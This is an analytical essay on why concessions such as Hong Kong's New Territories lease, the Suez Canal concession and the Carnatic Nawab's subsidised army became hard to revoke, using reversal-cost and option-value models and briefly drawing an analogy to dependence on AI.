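# Why concessions that looked reversible became irreversible, and what this implies for dependence on AI

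## What a concession is and when it can no longer be taken back

A concession is a right over territory, revenue, justice, defence or trade that one party, the grantor, gives to another, the holder, while keeping formal title to it. Rulers have made such grants since the early Middle Ages, and many expected to be able to withdraw them. Some later found that they could not, although no one had changed the terms.

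Four mechanisms may explain why a concession can no longer be taken back. The holder builds sunk infrastructure, which cannot be moved and would be costly to replace. The grantor's own forces and skills decay. Local groups come to depend on the arrangement for their income. And the grantor falls into debt to the holder. The same mechanisms may also explain whether people, firms and governments that hand tasks to AI systems will be able to take those tasks back.

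Concessions can be military, judicial, fiscal or commercial. In the 1882 Treaty of Chemulpo, Korea made a military concession by allowing Japan to station troops in the country. The Ottoman sultan Suleiman I made a judicial one in 1536, when he let French consuls try French subjects in his empire under French law, a type of right called extraterritoriality. Japan made a fiscal concession in 1858, when it accepted low, fixed import duties and gave up the power to change them on its own. Saladin's 1173 charter to the Republic of Pisa was a commercial concession. None of these grants transferred sovereignty over territory, so Suleiman still ruled the places where French consuls held court.

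*Imperial Wreckage*, an article on sovereignty and security in the post-Soviet states, divides sovereignty into control rights and use rights. Control rights are formal legal ownership of an asset or territory, while use rights are the right to take the benefits and bear the costs of using it. A state can sell or lend use rights while keeping control rights, much as an owner lets a house. Cooley and Spruyt add in *Contracting States* that such transfers are often incomplete contracts, which the parties leave ambiguous on purpose and expect to renegotiate. The outcome for the grantor then depends on the strength of its position at renegotiation, which can differ a good deal from its position at signing.

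### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People use "irreversible" to mean three things. The first is that a right has been surrendered permanently in law, as when China ceded Hong Kong Island to Britain in 1842. The second is that nothing can undo a loss, such as the extinction of a species. The third is practical irreversibility, where the grantor can still legally revoke a concession but would lose more by revoking it than by leaving it in place. The question of why concessions that looked reversible became irreversible is about this third meaning.

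The legal terms of a concession do not always determine whether it can be taken back in practice. Britain had a perpetual right to Hong Kong Island but returned it in 1997. The early Ottoman grants to foreigners bound only the sultan who made them, so each new sultan was free to drop them, but over time the grants became indefinite.

States try to protect themselves with legal terms, such as end dates. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, reports that in a random sample of international agreements, states chose a finite duration more often when the future was more uncertain and when they were more averse to risk, and less often when a finite term was more burdensome. An end date lets the grantor take back a concession without breaching the treaty. But it doesn't rebuild an army or pay off a loan, so a grantor with neither soldiers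 nor money may still renew when the term ends.

### The reversal-cost test

Reversal cost is everything the grantor must pay, lose or risk to take the right back at a given time. The grantor revokes the right only if the harm it expects from leaving the concession in place exceeds the reversal cost. The reversal cost has five parts, and each of the four mechanisms mainly raises one of them. The numbers in the table below are invented. The expected harm of the concession stays at 100, and the reversal cost is 20 on the day of the grant.

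| Part of reversal cost | What it covers | What raises it | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parts, on the day of the grant | ordinary friction and risk | – | 20 | 20 |
| Replacement | rebuilding or buying what the holder put in place | sunk infrastructure | 30 | 50 |
| Transition | getting by until the grantor can do the job again | loss of its own forces and skills | 25 | 75 |
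| Political cost | resistance at home | local groups that profit | 20 | 95 |
| Money owed | loans and compensation that fall due | debt to the holder | 40 | 135 |
| Retaliation | the risk that the holder answers with force | the holder's military strength | 0 | 135 |

After the first three mechanisms, the cost of revoking is 95, slightly less than the harm, so revoking is still worthwhile. Debt, the fourth mechanism, raises the cost to 135, and the grantor leaves the concession in place. Debt alone would have raised the cost only to 60, well short of the harm, but the other three had already used up most of the margin. An observer who arrived at that point would probably still blame the debt.

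A grantor that wants to make revoking worthwhile again need not undo the earlier changes in reverse order. If the grantor in the example replaces all the infrastructure, its cost of revoking falls from 135 to 105, which is still too high. Winning over the local groups alone would lower it to 115, and restoring the lost skills alone would lower it to 110. Paying off the debt is the only single step that makes revoking worthwhile. With other numbers the answer would differ, and a grantor may well spend years on a repair that leaves revoking too costly.

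The sum is a simplification. The costs interact; for example, a ruler without his own army has a harder transition and also more to fear from retaliation. The grantor is rarely one person, so a king who would lose his throne by revoking the concession may count a political cost that his subjects would gladly bear. The harm can also change. A holder who knows that the grantor will tolerate any harm below 135 has no reason to stop at 100, so a rising reversal cost makes the concession harder to end and also increases what the holder can extract under it.

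### The value of keeping the option open

One reason a grantor may accept such a concession is that it counts the benefits correctly but overlooks the flexibility it gives up. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses this problem for decisions such as whether to develop wild land, and Claude Henry published the same idea that year. The value of keeping that flexibility is called quasi-option value, or simply option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, says it arises when the future is uncertain, the step is irreversible, and the decision-maker can learn more by waiting.

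The clearest short statement of the mathematics comes from Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. There are two periods. A decision-maker can develop the land now, which settles the matter for both periods, or wait, learn what development is worth, and then choose. Someone who waits gets the better of the two outcomes in every state of the world, so the second period is worth the expected value of the maximum. Someone who ignores the coming information works out the average outcome of each choice and takes the higher, which gives the maximum of the expected values. The first quantity is never smaller than the second, and the gap between them is the option value:

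option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

The result holds even if the decision-maker is indifferent to risk. Fisher also showed that the formula matches the one economists Dixit and Pindyck use for a firm deciding whether to sink money into a factory now or a year later. Waiting has value only because the decision-maker learns something and can still use it to decide.

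The same frame applies to a concession, except that a concession can be reversed, though at a loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that from the second period on a grant will either be worth 120 to the ruler or do him harm of 100, with equal chances. Granting now is then worth 10 on average from the second period on. Waiting is worth 60 on average, because a ruler who waits will make the grant only in the good case. If a grant made today could never be withdrawn, waiting would therefore be worth 50 more, and the ruler should grant it now only if the first period alone brings him more than 50.

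Now suppose he can withdraw the grant at a cost of 20. In the bad case he pays 20 and escapes the harm, so granting at once is worth 50 on average (half of 120, less half of 20), and the advantage of waiting shrinks to 10. If an early start brings him 30, he should sign. But suppose the reversal cost has risen to 95 by the time he learns the truth. Withdrawing is still better than bearing the harm, but granting at once is now worth only 12.5. Waiting would have been better by 47.5, which is more than the 30 he gains from an early start. The concession is still reversible, but being able to reverse it has lost nearly all its value. The ruler's error was to use the reversal cost on the day of signing, when the grant itself was going to raise it.

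Some evidence suggests that people handle irreversible choices well when they can see that the choices are irreversible. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support in the laboratory for Henry's prediction that a person who expects more information later takes a less irreversible position today. It is very uncertain whether this carries over to rulers and ministers. If it does, they were less generally careless about irreversible steps than unable to recognise which steps were irreversible.

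Waiting is not always right, either. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails where the decision-maker has a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning he is very unwilling to accept less in one period in return for more in another. A ruler who must pay his troops this month is plausibly in that position. Fisher's model also assumes that information arrives over time whatever the decision-maker does, but a grantor who can learn what a concession is worth only by trying it gains nothing by waiting.

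### Bargaining over future bargaining power

Option value explains how a grantor might make an irreversible concession by mistake. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) shows that even a grantor that foresees everything may give way step by step. In its model, two states divide a territory. In each period the first state, the holder, takes a share x, and the second, the grantor, either accepts this or goes to war. War costs the grantor c and ends with one side owning everything. The holder's chance of winning, p(x), depends on the share it held in the previous period, so each concession makes the holder stronger in the next one.

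The grantor therefore compares fighting now, at today's odds, with one more period of peace followed by the chance to fight at slightly worse odds. If p(x) has no jumps and the territory divides finely enough, the holder can always find a demand small enough to make the two options equally good for the grantor. The holder makes that demand, the grantor accepts, and the same thing happens in the next period. Fearon proved that this pattern, commonly called salami tactics, is the game's only equilibrium in which every threat is credible.

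In the simplest version, the chance of winning a war equals the share of territory held, p(x) = x, and the grantor values territory in direct proportion to its size. Each slice is then c(1 − δ)², where c is the cost of war and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much weight the states give to the future. With δ = 0.9, c = 2 (twice what the whole territory yields in one period) and an even split at the start, each slice is 2 per cent of the territory. After ten rounds the holder has 70 per cent, and after twenty-five the grantor has ceased to exist, without a war. If territory had no effect on military strength, the holder would take 20 per cent at once and never ask for more. The grantor therefore resists harder when power is at stake, giving up 2 per cent at a time instead of 20, but it still loses everything because the demands continue.

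The war cost c corresponds to reversal cost in the test. The higher c is, the larger each slice. Fearon's model holds c fixed, but if each concession also raised c, as the four mechanisms would, the slices would grow with each concession.

Whether the slide happens depends on how steeply p(x) rises around an even split. If a small gain in territory shifts the odds a great deal, the side that starts out weaker loses all or nearly all of what it has. If the odds respond only weakly, the conceding side's reasons to resist grow faster than its strength declines, and the two sides settle into a stable balance from almost any starting point. So some concessions should stop on their own. A concession is more dangerous the more the right given up adds to its new holder's power to demand the next one.

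Fearon also found that a grantor may prefer to fight at once rather than concede anything if even a small concession would give the other side a sudden large advantage. His example is strategic ground such as the Golan Heights, whose holder cannot credibly promise not to exploit it. This suggests that a far-sighted grantor is most likely to be trapped by concessions made in small steps, none of them worth fighting over.

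The model omits the benefits that made each successive concession easier to accept in most real cases. Its grantor gets only a period of peace in return, whereas actual grantors usually wanted the troops, trade or money they were offered.

### The rival explanation

The grantor in Fearon's model gives way because it fears a war, and the same fear may explain many of the historical concessions. China signed the first of its nineteenth-century treaties with the Western powers after losing a war to Britain, and Japan signed its first in 1854 with American warships offshore. On this view, the holder's force kept the concessions from being taken back. The risk of retaliation, which the invented example set at zero, would have exceeded the harm by itself, and the railways, the idle regiments, the local profiteers and the loans would be incidental.

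If force alone kept a concession in place, the grantor should have recovered its right soon after the military balance shifted, whatever the holder had built or lent. If the four mechanisms mattered, some grantors should have remained bound to holders who could no longer punish them or would not have tried.

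## Infrastructure that could not be moved or replaced

Ports, railways and canals stay where they are when the military balance shifts, so they might preserve a concession after its holder has lost the power to enforce it. Once the holder builds fixed works under the concession, such as a harbour, the surrounding economy adapts to them. Factories open near the harbour, workers settle near the factories, and merchants let the older routes fall into disuse. If the grantor later wants its right back, it can buy the works, seize them and try to run them without the holder, or close them and lose the service.

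Whether the grantor can run this infrastructure itself depends mostly on knowledge. A government that seizes a canal gets the channel and the dredgers, but it doesn't automatically get pilots who can steer a tanker through, because the holder's staff can leave overnight.

### Hong Kong

*To Educate Deng*, an article on Margaret Thatcher's 1982 visit to Beijing, describes how Britain acquired Hong Kong in three stages. China permanently ceded Hong Kong Island in 1842 and the Kowloon peninsula and Stonecutters Island in 1860. In June 1898 it leased Britain the land north of Kowloon and more than 200 islands for 99 years. The British argued that they needed this land to protect Hong Kong Island, according to a report by the Australian Parliament. The leased area, known as the New Territories, made up 92 per cent of the colony and was the only part that was a concession, because China had ceded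 the rest outright.

The end date caused trouble within a generation. Settlers and businesses in the New Territories wanted secure tenure, but the normal land lease in Hong Kong ran for 75 years, so new leases would have run past 1997. In *Land leases in the new territories* (1929), a Colonial Office file, an official listed the options, including ignoring "merely legal considerations" and granting the 75 years anyway. The government eventually set all land leases there to end three days before Britain's own lease.

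Otherwise the boundary made little difference to what the colony built. It put new works where there was room, mostly on the leased side. By the early 1980s the New Territories had more than half the population, all the major reservoirs, the container port, and most of the industry and generating capacity. As a result, the part that Britain owned permanently could no longer supply itself. In *Future of Hong Kong* (1982), a secret study for Thatcher, Foreign and Commonwealth Office officials noted that even the airport stood on reclaimed land that was technically in the New Territories.

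While the lease had decades to run, this integration strengthened Britain's hold, because China could not take back the New Territories without damaging a city that earned it a good deal of money. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, made a similar point in the House of Commons in May 1984 (Hansard, 1984). He said nobody in the 1960s thought the garrison could hold out for more than a few days, and that China could have taken the colony without soldiers by cutting off its water. In his view, China held back for nearly 40 years because it earned hard currency from Hong Kong, partly by selling it water, food and electricity.

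If Healey was right, force alone did not keep this concession in place, because China tolerated a holder it could have expelled at any time. The case that sunk infrastructure kept it in place is weaker, because the reservoirs and docks were only part of the trading economy China stood to lose. Healey also inferred China's motives from its restraint.

The integration began to work against Britain as the end of the lease approached. Power stations, a new airport and similar projects took 12 to 20 years to pay off, according to the FCO's *The Future of Hong Kong* (1982), so a project with a 20-year payback had to open by 1977 to break even before the lease ended in 1997. The replacement airport would have cost about £4 billion, which could not be recovered by 1997, and officials concluded that they could not decide on it while the uncertainty lasted. Similarly, Hong Kong homes whose land leases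 will need extending after 2047 now sell at a discount, which grows as that year approaches, according to He, Hu and Wang.

In 1979 the governor, Murray MacLehose, tried to remove the date by proposing that land leases run for as long as Britain administered the territory. According to Lui, the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping replied that investors could put their hearts at ease, but advised against any wording that mentioned continuing British administration. British officials also considered extending their own powers past 1997 by an Order in Council, a form of executive legislation. British law allowed this, but under international law the extension would have held only as long as China did not object. Britain also could not return the New Territories and keep the rest, because officials expected that the ceded land would not be viable as a separate dependency.

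Britain offered to recognise Chinese sovereignty over all of Hong Kong if Britain could continue to administer the territory. The foreign secretary, Sir Geoffrey Howe, told the Commons in December 1984 that the government had pursued this for 12 months and dropped it only when the talks were about to break down (Hansard, 1984). The UK and Chinese governments' *Joint Declaration on the Question of Hong Kong* followed that month. It provided for China to resume sovereignty over Hong Kong Island, Kowloon and the New Territories on 1 July 1997. Britain therefore gave up the 8 per cent of the land that it had been entitled to keep for ever, along with the 92 per cent whose lease was running out.

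Howe told the House that the ceded land was not viable on its own, and an official draft in the FCO's *Future of Hong Kong* (1984) claimed that the government had had "no real choice". The claim was probably sincere, even though ministers who had just given up a colony had an obvious reason to make it, because officials had reached the same view in secret before the negotiations. But it is incomplete, because China had never accepted that the two cessions were valid and wanted the whole territory back regardless of its water supply. Integration with the leased land took away Britain's fallback of keeping only the ceded land, which China's military strength would have made hard to defend anyway.

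China also had to keep Hong Kong working after the handover, so it kept the people who ran it. Under the Joint Declaration, civil servants, police and judges could stay in their posts on terms at least as good as before. British and other foreign staff could stay too, though not as heads of major departments. Private container terminals could keep operating, and China promised to leave the legal and economic systems basically unchanged for 50 years. China therefore recovered the infrastructure together with the knowledge needed to operate it, and in return accepted limits on its own power.

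### The Suez Canal

Egypt had no such agreement with the staff of the Suez Canal. In 1854 its viceroy, Said Pasha, gave a Frenchman, Ferdinand de Lesseps, the right to form a company to build and operate a canal between the Mediterranean and the Red Sea. A fuller concession followed in 1856. The company owed Egypt 15 per cent of the net profits and could run the canal for 99 years from its opening, after which the canal would pass to the Egyptian state. The canal opened in November 1869, so the concession was due to expire in 1968. Historical RFA's *Suez 1956* notes that the company had its legal seat and administration in Paris. In 1875 debt forced Egypt to sell its own large shareholding to the British government.

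On 26 July 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal Company, 12 years before Egypt was due to receive the canal. Many in Britain said that Egypt could not run it without British pilots. The canal was 103 miles long, and the largest tankers cleared the bottom by inches. At midnight on 14 September, 93 of the company's pilots walked out. Time's *Nasser Reacts* reported that 65 pilots remained, only 33 of whom had experience on the canal.

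Traffic continued after the pilots left. The first full convoy, of 13 ships, left Port Said at 2:30 that morning, and another of 29, the largest in months, arrived from the south on schedule. A week later Time's *Under New Management* counted 2,432 ships since the nationalisation, 301 of them since the walkout, or roughly 300 a week both before and after it. The Egyptians had cut the daily convoys from three to two but restored the third within days.

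The canal had barely enough pilots, however. Only seven of those available met the old company's standard for handling big ships. One of them, Ibrahim el Shiaty, took an Italian supertanker through in ten hours, on his third full-length trip in five days. Insurers raised their rates for the passage by 150 per cent, and some British and French ships went round Africa instead, which helped to prevent jams. The commentary to a newsreel from that month, held by Learning on Screen, called the number of Egyptian pilots sufficient for "the reduced traffic". The weather was also good on the first day. One week under these conditions is weak evidence that so few pilots could have kept the canal running for a year.

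Egypt could hire and train replacement pilots. Fifteen came from the Soviet Union and four from Yugoslavia, and a former Kiel Canal pilot stood beside Shiaty on the bridge, taking notes. Egypt planned to put 60 more of its own pilots to work after a month's training. Hansard (1958) records that in May 1958 the Labour MP Emrys Hughes asked the government why more ships were using the canal than two years earlier. He was making a political point rather than presenting statistics, but by then no one could seriously argue that the canal needed its old pilots. Their skill had been scarce only in Egypt, and experienced seamen could learn it on the job.

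Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in the autumn of 1956. Egypt closed the Suez Canal for five months by sinking ships in it, and Britain rationed petrol until May 1957. Egypt kept the canal with the support of the United Nations and the United States, according to the Imperial War Museums. In 1958 it agreed to compensate the canal company's shareholders.

Military force explains the timing of the Suez nationalisation better than infrastructure does. British troops had left the canal zone only weeks before Nasser nationalised the canal company, and the attempt to reverse the nationalisation failed when the United States opposed it. After nearly 90 years, the company's fixed works had not bound Egypt to it and, if anything, gave Nasser a reason to seize it.

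### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon made this into a general theory about multinational companies and the countries where they invest. Before a company invests, it can go elsewhere, and it may have skills that the host country lacks, so the host has to offer good terms. Once the company has sunk its money into a mine or an oilfield, it can no longer credibly threaten to leave. The host gradually learns the business, and local competitors may appear. If profits turn out to be higher than expected, the original terms start to look too generous. The host then raises taxes, adds conditions or takes the whole investment. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. It predicts the opposite of lock-in, because works that the company can't move give the grantor leverage over it.

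The wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s seemed to confirm the theory, but later studies gave it less support. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reviews these studies and reports a widely held view among scholars of international business that such bargains seldom obsolesced in practice.

Even in mining, where the theory should work best, the outcome varied. Chile nationalised two American copper companies in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances in Chile and abroad, and it recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Anaconda had no domestic allies and received nothing. Theodore Moran, who studied the case, concluded that companies could protect themselves by reducing their exposure and making it more damaging for the host country to act against them. Oil companies in Canada could not move their wells, but they could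 withhold much of what the country wanted from them. They defeated the National Energy Program, a government plan for the industry, by moving their rigs out of the country, cancelling new investment and enlisting the American government.

Manufacturing fits Vernon's theory worst. Stephen Kobrin found little sign that bargains with manufacturers obsolesced, especially in high technology. However, he measured success by the share of a subsidiary that the foreign company owned, so he could have missed governments that raised taxes without changing ownership. Sushil Vachani's study of foreign subsidiaries in India between 1973 and 1985 found that companies kept their terms better over time if their technology was advanced or if their investment was large. The finding on size counts against Vernon's theory, because a company with more sunk investment should be easier for a government to pressure.

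Mexico's car industry went furthest in the opposite direction. Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe found that the government was strongest when foreign manufacturers were first seeking access to the Mexican market. The manufacturers gained bargaining power once they had built ties with local suppliers and customers, and the promise of further technology kept the government interested. The lock-in mechanism operated here even though the plants were as immovable as many mines.

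### When sunk works favour the grantor

Lock-in and the obsolescing bargain begin with the same fixed works and differ over what the grantor can do with them. The reversal-cost test in the previous section treated infrastructure purely as an added cost of revoking. But works that earn money are also a prize, and a simple formula can include both sides. Let S be what the service is worth to the grantor's own economy, T the income that the works earn for the holder, and K the compensation that the grantor will have to pay. Let q be the share of the service that the grantor can keep going without the holder, between 0 and 1. The works then change the reversal cost by:

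K + (1 − q)S − qT

A grantor that revokes the concession pays the compensation, loses the part of the service that it can't maintain, and collects the income from the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing the whole service would cost the grantor 60 (S), the income from the full service is 40 (T), and the compensation is 20 (K). A grantor that can keep only 30 per cent of the service going faces an extra cost of 50, so the works make revoking less attractive. One that can keep 90 per cent going gains 10, so the works make revoking more attractive, as Vernon expected. The grantor breaks even at 80 per cent.

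Suez was close to the favourable extreme. Egypt kept nearly all of the service running, and most of the ships were foreign, so the tolls probably mattered more to Egypt than the passage itself. The Mexican government was in roughly the opposite position. It could have seized the car plants, but not the next model or the parent company's technology, and many local firms depended on both. A government gains little leverage from being able to seize works that need a steady supply of something only the holder can provide.

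The obsolescing bargain requires a grantor that can pay less than the full value of the income it takes over, which Chile managed with Anaconda but not with Kennecott. If the grantor must pay full value, K equals T and the formula reduces to (1 − q)(S + T), which is never negative, so even a grantor that runs the works perfectly only breaks even.

Many states have since made underpayment harder for themselves. In the 1970s, 86 governments supported a United Nations resolution allowing a state that expropriated foreign property to decide the compensation itself. Yet many developing countries went on to sign bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. Guzmán, in *Bilateral Investment Treaties*, attributes this to competition, since each country gains an edge over its rivals by making a binding promise to investors, although developing countries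 as a group may end up worse off. In the formula, each country raised K to attract the works.

Holders also anticipate the danger. Schnitzer's *Expropriation and Control Rights* models an investor who fears "creeping expropriation", the gradual loss of an investment's returns once the money is sunk. This investor puts in too little if its alternatives are too weak, and may put in too much if they are too strong. The host government has a reason for restraint too, because taking returns from current investors will make it harder to attract others. A grantor known for seizing works may therefore never get valuable ones built, much as the approach of 1997 left Hong Kong without a decision on its airport.

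The location of infrastructure also matters. Egypt could seize the canal because it ran through Egypt, but a country whose firms rely on AI data centres abroad has no comparable asset to seize. In Hong Kong, the land ceded to Britain depended on infrastructure in the territory that Britain had to return. This would have weakened Britain's position even if China had been unable to operate that infrastructure.

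The quantity q depends more than the others in the formula on choices that the grantor and the holder make while the concession is running. Shiaty had spent ten years on the canal under the old company and was one of only three Egyptians to reach its first-class rating. If the company had employed no Egyptian pilots, Nasser would have taken over the same canal with far fewer people able to use it or teach the recruits.

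## Loss of the grantor's own forces and skills

Shiaty could take over the Suez convoys because he had kept piloting ships while foreigners ran the canal. But many concessions take the work away from the grantor's people. If the grantor disbands its forces, the soldiers still know how to fight, and a ruler with money can recall many of them within months. If its people forget a skill through lack of practice, somebody has to retrain them. If the holder did the work from the start, the grantor's people may never have learned the skill, and the grantor has to find a teacher, who may well be the holder. The same distinction applies when people hand work to AI systems, because older workers once did that work themselves and newcomers may never learn it.

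In the reversal-cost test, all of these losses raise the cost of the transition. Let t be the number of months before the grantor can do the job again. A grantor that dismisses the holder at once goes without the service and loses tL, where L is the monthly harm of doing without. One that keeps the holder on while it rebuilds pays for the service twice, at an extra cost of tD, where D is the monthly cost of the duplicate. If it can afford either course, the transition costs:

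t × min(L, D)

L is very large for a state with a hostile neighbour, so in practice the state has to pay for two armies until its own is ready. The holder can raise t by withholding weapons or instructors.

### The army the Nawab paid for

Muhammad Ali Khan ruled the Carnatic, the region around Madras in south-east India, as its Nawab. He owed his throne to the English East India Company, which had backed him against a rival supported by the French. In the mid-1760s he agreed to pay for a joint force of sepoys (Indian infantrymen) under the Company's officers. *Nawabi Karnatak* (Wibulsilp, 2019) traces what happened to this force and to the Nawab's other troops over the next 30 years.

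In February 1766 the Company's directors in London wrote to Madras that they wanted "almost the whole military force" of the province under their own orders. They told their officers to hide from the soldiers that the Nawab was paying them. A British civilian official was to pay each man directly, so that no money passed through an Indian chief's hands. The men were to wear a different uniform from the Nawab's other troops and carry British colours. The directors evidently thought that soldiers would obey whoever appeared to pay them.

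The Nawab had promised to disband his private troops once the joint force existed, but he recruited more. The Company estimated that he had at least 20,000 in both 1767 and 1769. By the early 1770s he had several thousand cavalry and 12 battalions of his own, probably of about 1,000 men each. European officers had drilled seven of the battalions. He seems to have regarded the Company as one supplier of soldiers among several. He called the land he had granted it a *jagir*, a type of grant whose holder owed the ruler military service.

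The Nawab still kept an army, but he had made the mistake of letting someone else command the best part of it. He saw the consequences in the Mysore war of 1767 to 1769. Hyder Ali, the ruler of Mysore to the west, devastated the Carnatic, while the joint force and the Nawab's private troops failed to work together in the field. In 1769 the Company's government at Madras made peace over the Nawab's protests. He announced that he would abolish the joint force and remove the Company's officers from his inland forts, but did neither. Wibulsilp thinks he never meant to. Hyder Ali was still next door, so the Nawab could hardly risk even a short period without his best troops.

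The dispute over Tanjore made it plainer how little control the Nawab had over the troops he paid for. In February 1771 the raja of Tanjore, a wealthy neighbour whom the Nawab considered his subject, sent troops into two smaller territories that the Nawab claimed to protect. The Nawab was then paying for seven battalions of the joint force and asked for three of them. He offered to put his own British cavalry commander in charge and promised not to attack Tanjore itself. The governor of Madras refused and said the Company would withdraw all its officers if the Nawab insisted on sending the troops. The Nawab complained, "Surely they are mine as I pay them", but the governor told the British king's representative that the troops were "absolutely the Company's".

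In July the governor agreed to march after all. The Nawab's British secretary, Paterson, heard that the raja had been paying the governor 30,000 pagodas (gold coins worth about eight shillings each) a year, and that the Nawab had won the governor over by promising about 100,000. Three months later the Company's general made peace, again against the Nawab's wishes. The Nawab got his conquest in 1773, but in return he promised to pay for the whole expedition and to support ten battalions instead of seven, even though he could not command them.

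### The attempt to rebuild

Panikkar (1929), in *The Evolution of British Policy Towards Indian States, 1774-1858*, wrote that Hyder Ali's invasion had forced the Nawab into "a helpless dependence on the Madras authorities". Panikkar added that nothing yet limited the Nawab's army or his relations with other states. "Helpless" overstates the Nawab's dependence over the next few years, when he made a serious attempt to free himself.

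The Nawab began by trying to weaken the Company's control over the joint force. After the conquest he demanded that the force leave Tanjore, and the Company moved its men to the nearby fort of Vellum. He also asked that each battalion's European commander pay the men, as he believed was done in Bengal, arguing that Indian soldiers had always been loyal to the officer who paid them and led them into battle. Wibulsilp suspects that he also wanted more influence over the army. He was good at winning over individual British officers, often with presents, and might have found an army loyal to its captains easier to influence than one that depended on the Madras council.

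Meanwhile the Nawab planned a replacement. In December 1773 his second son presented a scheme for 12 disciplined infantry battalions with artillery, which the Nawab would command, and another 12 or 15 lower-grade battalions to collect revenue. The Nawab also wanted 6,000 cavalry in six regiments, about twice as many as he had. The cavalry was already the part of his army that British officers respected. He meant to drill it in the European manner, under officers with no ties to the Company.

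The Nawab found these officers easily because he offered better pay and higher rank than the Company. British soldiers applied to join him throughout 1773 and 1774, most of them just after their contracts with the Company had ended. The Company feared losing its talented officers. It also refused to let the Nawab's captains command its own lieutenants, and the quarrel over this continued until at least 1775.

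Weapons were harder to get. The directors secretly ordered Madras to supply the Nawab's private troops with old and inferior arms and keep the better ones for the Company. He responded by buying arms, often smuggled, from Danish and other traders along the coast. In 1775 he asked the Company for up to 700 tons of military stores, worth £76,000, and it agreed, partly to discourage the smuggling. The Nawab also made weapons. When Paterson visited the palace at Trichinopoly in 1774, he found foundries under a European officer, good field guns and many skilled gunsmiths.

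A lack of skill therefore does not explain why the rebuilding failed. The Nawab still depended on foreigners to lead and drill his best infantry, but he could hire them himself, from several countries, and dismiss them. He had most of what a new army needed, but not the money to maintain it alongside the old one.

The Nawab had counted on the revenue of Tanjore, but in 1775 the Company's directors decided that the conquest had been improper and ordered Madras to return the kingdom to its raja, which it did in April 1776. A year later the Nawab owed his private troops 700,000 pagodas and faced mutinies. British creditors lent him 400,000 pagodas, about £160,000, with the Company's guarantee. The loan contract required him to disband 9,000 infantry and some of his cavalry. He could no longer afford two armies, and he still had to pay for ten battalions of the joint force, which did not obey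 him, so he had to cut his own troops.

Hector Munro, a British commander, alleged in 1778 that the Nawab was feigning poverty and had encouraged his own cavalry to mutiny so that the Company would demand less of him. Wibulsilp considers such suspicions plausible because the Nawab was still investing heavily in trade. If Munro was right, the deception was badly timed, because Hyder Ali invaded again in 1780.

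That war ended the attempt. In December 1781 the Nawab assigned the Carnatic's revenue to the Company for five years and kept only a sixth for his own expenses, barely enough to maintain his private troops. In May 1784 the governor of Madras, George Macartney, forbade anyone in the Carnatic to recruit sepoys without his permission. Until then even the Company had needed the Nawab's order to raise men there. In August Macartney disbanded the cavalry that the Nawab had sent to help in the war, and allowed him a single regiment of 500 horsemen. He enrolled the discharged men, whose training the Nawab had paid for, in two new Company regiments, and imprisoned as mutineers some who refused out of loyalty to the Nawab.

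By 1787, when the Nawab signed a new treaty with the Company, his private army had probably disappeared. The treaty was a subsidiary alliance, in which an Indian ruler paid for Company troops to defend his state and gave up an independent foreign policy. The Nawab got his revenue back but had to pay 900,000 pagodas a year towards defence, besides instalments on his debts, and needed the Company's consent to negotiate with other states. One article let him request troops to keep order and collect revenue. He used it in 1789 and 1790 to send the Company's soldiers against two rebellious chiefs, and officials in London protested that he was treating them as "Mercenaries". They then had Madras guarantee the chiefs' rights against him, and a treaty of 1792 gave the Company control of revenue collection in a number of districts held by such chiefs. The Nawab died in 1795, and the Company annexed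 the Carnatic in 1801, after his son's death.

Wibulsilp attributes the Nawab's failure largely to changes in Britain. For years he had survived by skillfully setting British officials against one another. Pitt's India Act of 1784 put the Company under a government board, and its officers became less free to make private bargains. This explains when he failed, but not why he needed the goodwill of British officials to move battalions he was paying for.

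Macartney was able to disband the Nawab's cavalry because the Company had by far the stronger army in the Carnatic, but the Nawab had paid for much of that army for nearly 20 years. The forces he had lost were partly the same battalions that gave the Company its power to retaliate, so the case cannot cleanly separate the effect of losing them from the effect of the Company's power. It does fit Fearon's model, since the battalions the Nawab paid for strengthened the Company for its next demand.

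### Hyderabad and the purpose of the alliances

The Nizam of Hyderabad, who ruled a large state in central India, kept an infantry corps under French officers. In 1798 Britain was at war with France, and the new governor-general, the future Marquess Wellesley, wanted the corps gone. On 1 September the Nizam signed a treaty to dismiss the Frenchmen and disperse their troops. *The Marquess Wellesley K.G. in India 1798-1805*, a manuscript essay, adds that the recent death of the corps's commander, Raymond, made the dismissal much easier. In return the East India Company provided a permanent force of 6,000 sepoys with British officers.

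The Nizam relied on foreign officers both before and after the treaty, so he gave up little military skill of his own. But Raymond had been his employee, whereas the new officers took orders from the Company. The Nawab had tried to rebuild his army by hiring Europeans, but the treaty barred the Nizam from employing any without the Company's consent.

At first the Nizam could use the new force only in external wars, so he still needed his own troops to keep order. A second treaty, in October 1800, enlarged the force and let him call on it against rebellious subjects. To pay for it, he ceded in perpetuity the lands he had gained from Mysore. He could no longer fall behind on a cash subsidy, but he also could not get the lands back simply by deciding he no longer wanted the troops. According to Panikkar, the main features of the alliance were that it could not be dissolved, that it stationed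 troops inside the Nizam's territory, and that it isolated him diplomatically.

Wellesley wrote to the Company's Resident, its representative at the Nizam's court, that the aim was to place the main Indian states in "such a degree of dependence on the British power" that they would lack the means to act against it. Accounts disagree on the date of this dispatch, which WordDisk's *Subsidiary alliances* gives as February 1804. If that date is right, Wellesley wrote it more than five years after the first Hyderabad treaty and three years after the annexation of the Carnatic. The dispatch is good evidence of what he thought the alliances were for, but weaker evidence of what earlier officials intended. The directors' letter of 1766 shows that they wanted to control the Nawab's army, but not that they had a policy for the whole of India yet.

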